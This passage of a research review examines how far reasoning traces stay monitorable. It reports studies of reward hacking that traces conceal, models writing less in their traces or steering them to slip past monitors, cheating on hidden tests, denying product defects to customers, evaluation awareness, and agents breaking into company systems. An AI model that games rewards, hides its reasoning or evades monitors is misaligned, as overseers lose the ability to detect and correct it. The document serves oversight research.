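| Mixed, without instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column gives the largest gain at any checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so fluctuation alone would make it positive. Science training may therefore not have helped, and it clearly lowered Qwen3-4B's scores on the programming and sandbagging tests. The late column measures changes from the early peak, and only the full mixture added much after that point.

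Instruction-following data trains the model to satisfy checkable constraints on its response. Adding 600 steps of this training to a model already trained on the other three kinds of data also worked well. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.639 with the extra stage, compared with 0.542 for the mixture without instruction following. The smaller model's best scores were 0.566 and 0.420. But the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps, while the others trained for 800. Training on instruction-following data alone also made the smaller model considerably less capable.

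A model could apparently become more capable without becoming easier to monitor. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated positively with g-mean² for some combinations of model and subject and negatively for others.

The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on mathematics problems it could usually solve, and 0.21 after training on ones it usually got wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correct answers were too rare on the hard problems for the model to learn a consistent way of reasoning. Scores were also lower on harder test questions, which agrees with Anthropic's result. A model that can't work out the answer may rely on the hint without saying so.

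Xiong and colleagues found that raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps, because OpenAI varied how long models reasoned after training. Still, developers can't assume that allowing longer reasoning will always produce more informative traces.

### How a trace can inform without driving the answer

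Xiong and colleagues then looked for internal changes that accompanied the gains. Checkpoints with lower entropy, meaning more predictable responses, usually scored higher. The correlation between entropy and score was about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. They also measured attention, which a transformer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Scores were higher when the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, but lower when the answer attended more to the trace. They conclude that the gains came mainly from more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than stronger reliance on the trace.

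A trace can reveal why a model chose an answer without helping to produce it. Suppose that a prompt includes the professor's remark, and the model picks up the suggested answer directly in its forward passes. In nine traces out of ten, it also repeats the remark while summarising the question, and it never mentions a professor when the prompt lacks the remark. A monitor that flags every mention of a professor would have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 1, for a g-mean² of 0.9. Yet deleting the trace would leave every answer unchanged, because the prompt causes the answer and the repeated remark separately.

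So a trace can still be useful to a monitor even if it has low causal importance, as Yu and colleagues measured on many puzzles. It can also be useful if it skips steps that the monitor can fill in. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows the multiplication table can still follow the trace. The loan traces, by contrast, affected the recommendation but concealed the reason for it.

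The evidence against stronger reliance is inconclusive, however, because attention shows where a model reads from but not whether what it read changed the answer. Xiong and colleagues also altered the conclusions at the ends of traces and checked whether the answers changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher hint scores followed the altered conclusions more closely on most tasks, which suggests they relied on their traces more. The smaller model's results were mixed.

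If a trace is informative only because the model tends to repeat what is in the prompt, an outcome reward gives the model no incentive to keep doing so. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model scores well on hint tests even though its reasoning is a plausible rationalisation.

### When the cause is not in the prompt

In a hint test, the cause of the behaviour is in the prompt, where the model can quote it, whereas a habit learned from a faulty reward is in the model's weights. Yan and Hewitt tested habits of this second kind with three tasks in which the reward contradicted the instructions. In the first, the model was asked to stay within a word limit but was rewarded only for exceeding it. In the second, it was asked to compare two responses that people had rated equally, and was rewarded most for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one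 from Claude. In the third, it was asked for working code but was rewarded for programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

They trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on each task, along with control models that received the correct reward. The prompts were the same for both, so a monitor could not succeed by looking for a planted cue. These are averages over the three models:

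| Task | Outputs that exploited the reward | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Comparing responses | 98% | 0.02 |
| Code | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. On the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length while their traces were mostly about staying within the limit. On the coding task, some runs ended with traces as short as "Output code". When a trace still included a draft of the program, the monitor could check the draft and often caught the fault. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised g-mean² by only 0.09 on average, and not at all on the comparison task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

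The conflict between instructions and reward is not the whole explanation, because the average score on that task stayed about the same, at 0.19, when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. One model did become easier to monitor, though, because it listed many topics to cover, which suggested that a long response would follow.

They then checked whether the traces would discuss the reward if the prompt described it. Another language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and described what the reward seemed to favour. In a new run, half of the responses were generated from prompts that included this description. The description was left out for the training update, so that the model would learn to reason about the reward without seeing the description. The share of exploiting outputs that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The monitor also raised more false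 alarms for some correctly trained models, especially on the comparison task.

Models that learn to exploit rewards do not always become harder to monitor in other situations. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tracked two sets of such models on a coding test whose prompt nudged them to switch software libraries. As training progressed, detection fell from 75% to 25% for OLMo but stayed between 88% and 94% for GPT-OSS. The paper calls this result illustrative because it comes from few checkpoints and small samples.

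### Length penalties and KL terms

The reward in these experiments ignored the trace, but many training runs include a term that affects it indirectly. *Reasoning under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) studied several such terms, including length penalties and KL penalties. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2026) reports that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though some models learned to exploit rewards while reasoning in Chinese.

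Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three ways of shortening traces on three models with four to eight billion parameters. The first cuts off responses at a fixed limit. The second states a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it. The third rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They trained the models only on competition mathematics and tested them on other subjects.

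Traces up to 70% shorter still showed when a model had adjusted its advice to suit the user's views, and no g-mean² score on that test fell by more than 0.08. On medical questions with a misleading line such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens they fell by more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

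The loss depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's, not on their absolute length. With the 512-token target, OLMo still wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did under the fixed limit, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen.

Heavy compression hid the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor judged that 40% of its traces ignored it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". A reader of such a trace can see the cue but has no reason to think it decided the answer.

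Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured whether a trace helps another model predict answers to similar questions:

gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. The original OLMo model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After one kind of length training, the wording of its explanations hardly changed and they still named glucose, but its predictions no longer followed glucose reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

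A KL penalty can discourage particular statements in the trace without making it shorter. If the original model would write "I will exploit the faulty test" in one response out of 10,000 and the trained model writes it in half of its responses, the sentence adds about ln(0.5/0.0001) ≈ 8.5 to the divergence from the original model. With a penalty weight of 0.02, this lowers the reward by 0.17 points. A sentence about solving the problem properly, which both models write half the time, adds no penalty.

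If the model needs to reason about the exploit to find it, the reward for success can outweigh the penalty for departing from the original model. If it can find the exploit in a forward pass, it gets the same outcome reward whether or not the trace mentions the exploit, and the penalty favours the trace that doesn't. The same penalty may have helped to keep traces tied to their inputs in some of the *RAGEN-2* runs. Its effect on a monitor probably depends on whether the original model's way of writing still describes what the trained model does.

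### Graders that saw the traces

Companies have also put direct pressure on traces by accident. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that, during part of the training of several recent models, the language models that graded responses could see the traces. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assesses the evidence that this did little harm. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grades, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. Redwood mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. But the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training responses. If 0.1% of those mentioned a wish for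 power and received lower grades for it, only 15 in every million training responses would have been penalized this way. That might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing the monitorability score. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main reason. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace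 and its visible output, so training on the output also changes how it writes the trace, even if graders never see the trace.

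## Frontier models: what a monitor can rely on as models need less written reasoning

Developers most want to read the reasoning traces of their most capable models, but these models can also do the most without writing out their reasoning. How much this matters depends on why traces have been informative.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a trace to reveal misbehaviour. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, which they call the necessity to think out loud. Models also often write down their reasoning when they don't need to, which they call the propensity to think out loud.

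The necessity argument claims that a transformer must use its trace as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The limited depth of a forward pass supports the first claim, but the second depends on habits that models learn from human text and could lose.

When written reasoning is vestigial, a monitor has less reason to rely on a model's propensity to write down what drives its answers. The loan model could mostly apply the nationality rule without writing an analysis, and its reward didn't encourage it to discuss nationality in the analysis. The leftover text may still be informative, but the reward does nothing to keep it accurate.

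Outcome training can't undermine necessity in the same way, because no reward can make a long chain of dependent steps fit into a fixed number of layers. But outcome training or better pretraining can teach a model a shortcut that makes the chain unnecessary. A monitor can then rely only on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning for that task.

Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of trace monitoring's success so far came from models needing to reason in writing (necessity) and how much from their tendency to do so (propensity). A model that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a test may have needed to plan the exploit in writing, or it may have mentioned the exploit without needing to.

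The difference matters most when the monitor finds nothing. Suppose that 1% of a model's actions are harmful. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| | Harmful action requires a trace | Harmful action does not require a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions with a harmless-looking trace | 10% | 90% |
| Harmless actions with a harmless-looking trace | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of harm before reading the trace | 1% | 1% |
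| Chance of harm after reading a harmless-looking trace | 0.11% | 0.95% |

A harmless-looking trace makes harm about nine times less likely if the harmful action requires written planning, but hardly changes the estimate if it doesn't. A developer who wrongly assumes that the action requires written planning will be far too confident in a harmless-looking trace.

Even the first case may be too favourable. Korbak and colleagues point out that a trace can contain the innocent parts of the reasoning and leave out the incriminating part. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to outside servers, but they expect exceptions, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

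### Mathematics without written steps

How widely the necessity argument applies depends on a model's no-CoT capability, which is what it can do when it must answer without written reasoning. Researchers often express this capability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for the hardest problems the model can solve.

On December 2, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published new measurements of frontier models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes, so the solution time of problems within reach grew almost sevenfold.

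The minutes measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how many consecutive steps the model carries out in its forward passes. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that a model trained on a lot of text recognises immediately, and the remaining calculation may be short.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. AISI had tested Astra before its release in September, and OpenAI included the results in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests. In a post that month, *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the early estimate at about 30 minutes. He would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability.

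AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training. AISI also had little time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

Contamination would have to be severe to explain the whole difference between six and 40 minutes. But monitoring requires an estimate of what a model can do without written reasoning on tasks like the one being supervised, and competition mathematics is a rough guide to that. A model may be better at recognising standard mathematical problems than at planning a route through an unfamiliar computer network without writing it down.

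The mathematics result is part of a wider trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. In May, AISI had forecast this in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities.

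### Pretraining and architecture

In November 2026, Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of what makes traces more or less monitorable at each stage of a model's development. They tracked no-CoT capability and controllability, a model's ability to shape its trace on request. They found that no-CoT capability rises as base models get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also raise it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

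The standard measure of how well a base model predicts text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ_t ln p(o_t | o_<t))

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

It makes sense that lower perplexity would go with more silent reasoning, because people often leave out their working. Suppose a web page contains only "23 × 17 + 58 = 449". To give "449" a high probability, the model has to calculate it in its forward passes, since the page shows no steps. Pretraining thus directly rewards a model for working out answers without written steps, across an enormous amount of text. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives the same reward for a right answer with or without useful steps.

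draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on LessWrong, collects evidence for this link and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Some of the post's figures appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a digest written by an AI model, so they call for some caution. They put the no-CoT horizon of an internal OpenAI model at 25 minutes, with a range from 15 to 50. If the trend continues, models will do hour-long tasks without a trace by 2027.

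The post also checks the relationship on 25 open-weight models. Claude models sometimes reason even when told not to, so the post excludes any Claude model that did so on more than 10% of samples. For the rest, it marks the samples with reasoning as wrong, which can lower a model's score by at most ten percentage points.

All of this evidence is correlational. Models with lower perplexity are usually larger, and their developers may have trained them on more mathematics. Which of these factors raises no-CoT capability hardly matters to a monitor as long as developers keep improving them together, but it would matter to a developer who wanted better prediction without the silent reasoning. draganover thinks this is unlikely to work, and that holding perplexity constant would not be enough either, because a change of architecture can raise no-CoT capability by itself.

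GPT-6 Astra may be an example. According to Barlark, it scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 above the trend on another. Astra appears on trend in OpenAI's own chart because OpenAI included it when fitting the line.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose four generations of models can solve problems of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and a fifth reaches 64 minutes, with perplexity improving by the same amount each generation. On a logarithmic scale, a line fitted to the first four predicts 16 minutes for the fifth, which does four times better than that. A line fitted to all five predicts about 37 minutes, which the fifth model beats by a factor of only 1.7.

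The figures of 6.6 and 8 should be read with similar care because they measure distance relative to the scatter among earlier models. If those models lie close to the line, even a modest gap amounts to many standard deviations. Still, two models stand out on two benchmarks, which suggests that something besides better text prediction has changed.

On this evidence, frontier models need less written reasoning mainly because of pretraining and architecture, rather than outcome rewards. Pretraining and architecture largely determine how much of a task a model can do within its forward passes, and outcome training then does little to keep the written reasoning accurate for that part. Once a model can answer a six-minute task without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write for that task may be vestigial.

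### Control over the trace

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their reasoning traces was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or end every sentence with a given word.

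The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They usually interpreted the instructions correctly and often noted in the trace that they were failing, but didn't correct themselves. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised these rates only slightly. The researchers also used an automated search to find prompts that improved control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

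Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. The score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics.

By September, newer models were following the instructions much more often. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Mowshowitz thinks these figures understate the change, since Astra can fit more reasoning into a trace of the same length. Tomek Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Across several generations, control was also strongly correlated with how well models performed without a chain of thought.

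The OLMo run and Astra's training probably differed in more than scale. OLMo learned only from mathematics problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that current models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those interactions. A model that learns to write carefully in its messages might also write more carefully in its trace. If so, the rise in control comes from training that is no longer purely outcome-based. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these explanations for Astra.

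*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible during training, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that grading the thoughts caused the increase, and that rewarding results alone would have left the model about as open as it was.

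Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning trace than any current model, and that this went unnoticed because OpenAI's test did not exist when Google released the model. The low scores in March therefore applied to the 13 models in the study, but not to every frontier model of the time.

Models still find it harder to control what they write as the text gets longer. If a model succeeds 60.9% of the time over 1,000 tokens, and slips are equally likely anywhere in the text, it will avoid a slip over 10,000 tokens only about 0.7% of the time (0.609 to the power of 10). Real slips are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but AISI found the same tendency. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but still had great difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

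These tests measure whether a model can follow an explicit instruction about its writing. AISI has no figures on how often models shape their traces in ordinary use, and OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models with misaligned goals of their own.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it listed a loss of monitorability among the most important facts about the model's safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better able than GPT-5.6 Sol to control its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card calls the loss of monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

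OpenAI compared monitors that were given only the prompt and the trace, only the prompt and the actions, or everything. In practice, it monitors Astra with the last kind. Monitors given only the prompt and the actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models, but the monitor given everything did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths. Astra also writes fewer tokens, which gives a monitor less to read, but that can't fully explain the worse result, because it held when outputs of the same length were compared.

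The decline was uneven, and on some tests Astra was almost perfectly monitorable or close to Sol. Mowshowitz notes that the largest drops came on tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have a reason to hide its reasoning. He also mentions the simpler possibility that these tasks require less written reasoning. Both explanations predict much the same pattern, so separating them would require measuring how well Astra does each task without written reasoning.

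OpenAI found that prompting Astra to be less monitorable worked, but prompting it to be more monitorable did not.

Less informative traces also make other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, but if the flags depended partly on what the traces revealed, some of the improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The better performance of action monitors makes it unlikely that missed cases explain the whole difference. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of monitoring.

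The day before the release, Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. In such a model, text passes through some of the layers more than once before the model produces the next token. This allows more steps of computation that don't appear in the reasoning trace.

Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, denied that the company was using "neuralese", a term for models that reason mainly in internal activations instead of words. These statements imply a limit on how much looping there can be, but they don't describe the design. In December, draganover still described Astra's looped architecture as reported but not confirmed.

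A reasoning trace can increase the amount of computation a model chains together by far more than a factor of two. A hypothetical model with 100 layers can chain 100 layers of computation in one forward pass, or 200 if it passes through all of them twice. With a trace of 1,000 tokens, the same model can chain up to about 100,000 layers, because each new token starts another pass that can read the earlier tokens.

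The first reactions assumed a much more drastic change. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", although he expected the looping to be limited. He mainly feared that OpenAI would later scale it up. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, accused OpenAI of approaching a safety red line. After Pachocki's statement, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the news great because the increase in hidden depth seemed minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he was not too worried by twice GPT-4's layers, but thought a gradual slide towards many loops would be very bad.

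Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct pressure on the traces. Mowshowitz is sceptical, arguing that the fall is too large for the trend in capability to explain, that nobody appears to have predicted it, and that OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced control. He suggests other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the traces and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of how AI companies monitor models. He points out that OpenAI's explanation is the most worrying one, because a developer can reverse a mistake in training more easily than it can give up capability.

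The perplexity figures give Mowshowitz some support, since Astra lies well above the earlier trend, but they do not show that recurrent depth is the reason. A developer could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they have the loops, then comparing what they can do without written reasoning.

Three days after the release, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) described trace monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether alignment holds up in new situations. OpenAI planned to reward the results of reasoning but never supervise the reasoning itself, so that training would give the model no direct incentive to hide anything. It hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to keep the traces from being supervised. Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring is now "progressively diminishing".

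He gives three causes: the boundary between reasoning and supervised communication has blurred, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning. None of these is the drift that the vestigial-reasoning account predicts under a pure outcome reward. If anything, he is complaining in the first that training has moved away from pure outcome rewards.

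Pachocki hopes that OpenAI can improve monitoring, for example by training monitors with direct access to a model's internal activations. He also expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress. He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily.

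Some of his colleagues disagree about how much effort traces deserve. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called them too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and thinks that efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond them. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that people shouldn't break a method just because it will eventually fail, while it is still useful and has no replacement.

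Recent experience supports Shavit's view that traces are useful. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, said that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' traces. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, also draw on the incident, and argue that developers must not accept systems that nobody can scrutinise in order to get more capable AI.

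OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it has not said what that limit is. The European Union may add some outside pressure. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under its code of practice, the kind of reporting that Korbak, Pachocki and others requested in 2025 becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

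**GPT-6.2 Astra**, OpenAI's next version, came out in November and did not bring a clear recovery. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. In tests that give models a reason to avoid detection, recent models have escaped some monitors more often than their predecessors, partly by writing less. This apparently did not happen on tasks that required written reasoning. Vestigial reasoning can't explain why traces would shrink when the model knows about the monitor.

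### Long tasks and the limits of necessity

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It also sees no sign that the current trends will reverse by themselves. The two findings are consistent if models are getting better at short stretches of silent reasoning but still need a written trace for long, difficult work. We would expect this because a forward pass has limited depth, even in a model with some looping.

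According to Pachocki, monitoring a model's trace can cover the extra capability the model gains from reasoning in writing, but the model need not write down misaligned tendencies that don't depend on the trace. If a model can plan an attack only by reasoning for 20,000 tokens, a monitor has a chance to read the plan, but if the model can do the same planning in its forward passes, the plan may not appear in the trace.

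Mowshowitz objects that even a necessary trace may not reveal much. He compares it to the notebook of someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read it. The plotter can write down train schedules and the price of eggs without using a code, and keep their purpose in mind. Similarly, a model may need notes to complete a long task, but the part that would alarm a monitor may be short enough to leave out. A monitor can therefore rely on seeing only the steps that the model cannot hold internally, and these may not include its reasons.

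This objection is more serious for some tasks than others. When a model does a calculation or searches through unfamiliar software, it writes notes that show what it is working on, and a monitor that also sees its actions can compare the two. The model writes no such notes when a decision depends on a single fact, such as a loan applicant's nationality.

Traces also still contain much that models don't need to write. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Researchers know about this awareness largely because the models mention it. If later models stop mentioning it, the rate in the traces will fall even if the awareness doesn't, and a developer who reads only the traces could mistake the drop for an improvement.

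## Rewarding traces for carrying information

If outcome rewards don't keep a trace informative, developers could reward informative traces directly. Yu and colleagues tried this on puzzles by adding a reward for causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, with mixed results. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a separate training stage after the usual ones. This stage rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows, whether or not the answer is right.

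### The objective

The stage tries to increase I(O; Z | X), the mutual information between the trace Z and the output O, given the prompt X. (*RAGEN-2* measured the mutual information between prompt and trace instead.) To estimate it, the method samples n trace-output pairs for a prompt, as GRPO already does, and computes how probable each output is after each of the n traces. Pair i earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ln π(o_i | x, z_i) − ln((1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

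where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the output. The reward is high if the output is likely after its own trace and unlikely after the others.

Suppose a customer asks a support model whether a router has a known defect, and an internal report confirms that it does. The model must answer with one word. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Trace | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Reward |
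|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The report confirms the defect, so the answer is yes." | 0.95 | Yes | 0.64 |
| B: "The report confirms the defect, but I will deny it." | 0.05 | No | 0.64 |
| C: "I should read the question carefully and reply briefly." | 0.50 | Yes | 0 |

Each answer has an average probability of 0.5 across the three traces, so trace A earns ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.64. Training would make A and B more common and C rarer. The reward treats the honest trace and the openly dishonest one alike, since a reader can predict the answer from either. If all three traces were like A, each would earn zero, because swapping one for another would not change the answer's probability.

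The estimator comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. That paper shows that a monitor can work only if the trace carries some information about the output and the monitor can extract it. A trace in a private code could receive as much reward as one in plain English.

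The new method therefore adds a constraint that penalises the model if its outputs after a given trace drift from what the original model would have produced after the same trace. The model can still change which traces it writes, but it cannot easily give old words a new meaning. A budget, ε, sets how much drift to allow. The method also caps the highest rewards in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative traces. Capping rewards worked slightly better than rewarding the average in all 12 of the paper's comparisons.

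### Repairing damaged traces

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative for three reasons. The first was compression. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with a length penalty for 200 steps, then applied the new stage. A judge model rated each trace's coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, and the score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. The table gives the median trace length in tokens, then the average score, with ε set to 1.

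| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881; 3.79 | 258; 3.96 | 2,646; 3.87 |
| Compressed for 200 steps | 261; 3.48 | 89; 3.87 | 1,255; 3.63 |
| The same, then mutual-information training | 384; 3.66 | 119; 3.91 | 1,637; 3.69 |
| Compressed for only 100 steps | 367; 3.62 | 115; 3.91 | 1,583; 3.73 |

The new stage recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA Diamond, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, and kept roughly three quarters or more of the savings in length. Across all checkpoints and budgets, recovery ranged from 11.5% to 78.9%. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is therefore too strong for compression.

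As the last row shows, stopping the compression halfway produced traces of about the same length, with about the same scores, as adding the new stage. So this experiment does not rule out that the new stage only undoes part of the compression.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern, falling on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8% during compression and then rising to 64.2%. When Anwar and colleagues applied the new stage to the original model, accuracy never fell by more than a point on any of the three tests, and it rose by up to three points on AIME.

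The second kind of damage came from training against a monitor. A version of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, without showing any sign of this in its traces.

| Model | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
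| After, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, but cheating was much rarer. The share of all programs with undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% to about 17%.

Anwar and colleagues then swapped traces between the two models. The old model wrote correct programs 12.0% of the time after its own traces and 47.6% of the time after the new model's. The new model wrote correct programs 48.2% of the time after its own traces and 10.8% of the time after the old model's. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the traces, which is strong evidence that they were not vestigial.

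For the third test, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, then on others that described a monitor reading its traces. The new stage reduced its denials of real defects from 55.6% to 24.5%. The monitor flagged 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before the stage. The denial rate varied a lot between runs, and its average was lower 200 steps before the end, at 14.1%.

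In the last two tests, training improved what the models did as well as changing what they wrote. But the reward does not favour honesty, as trace B shows. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the programming model could more easily produce open reasoning followed by correct code than open reasoning about cheating. A model with the opposite tendency might learn to cheat openly.

### Models with undamaged traces

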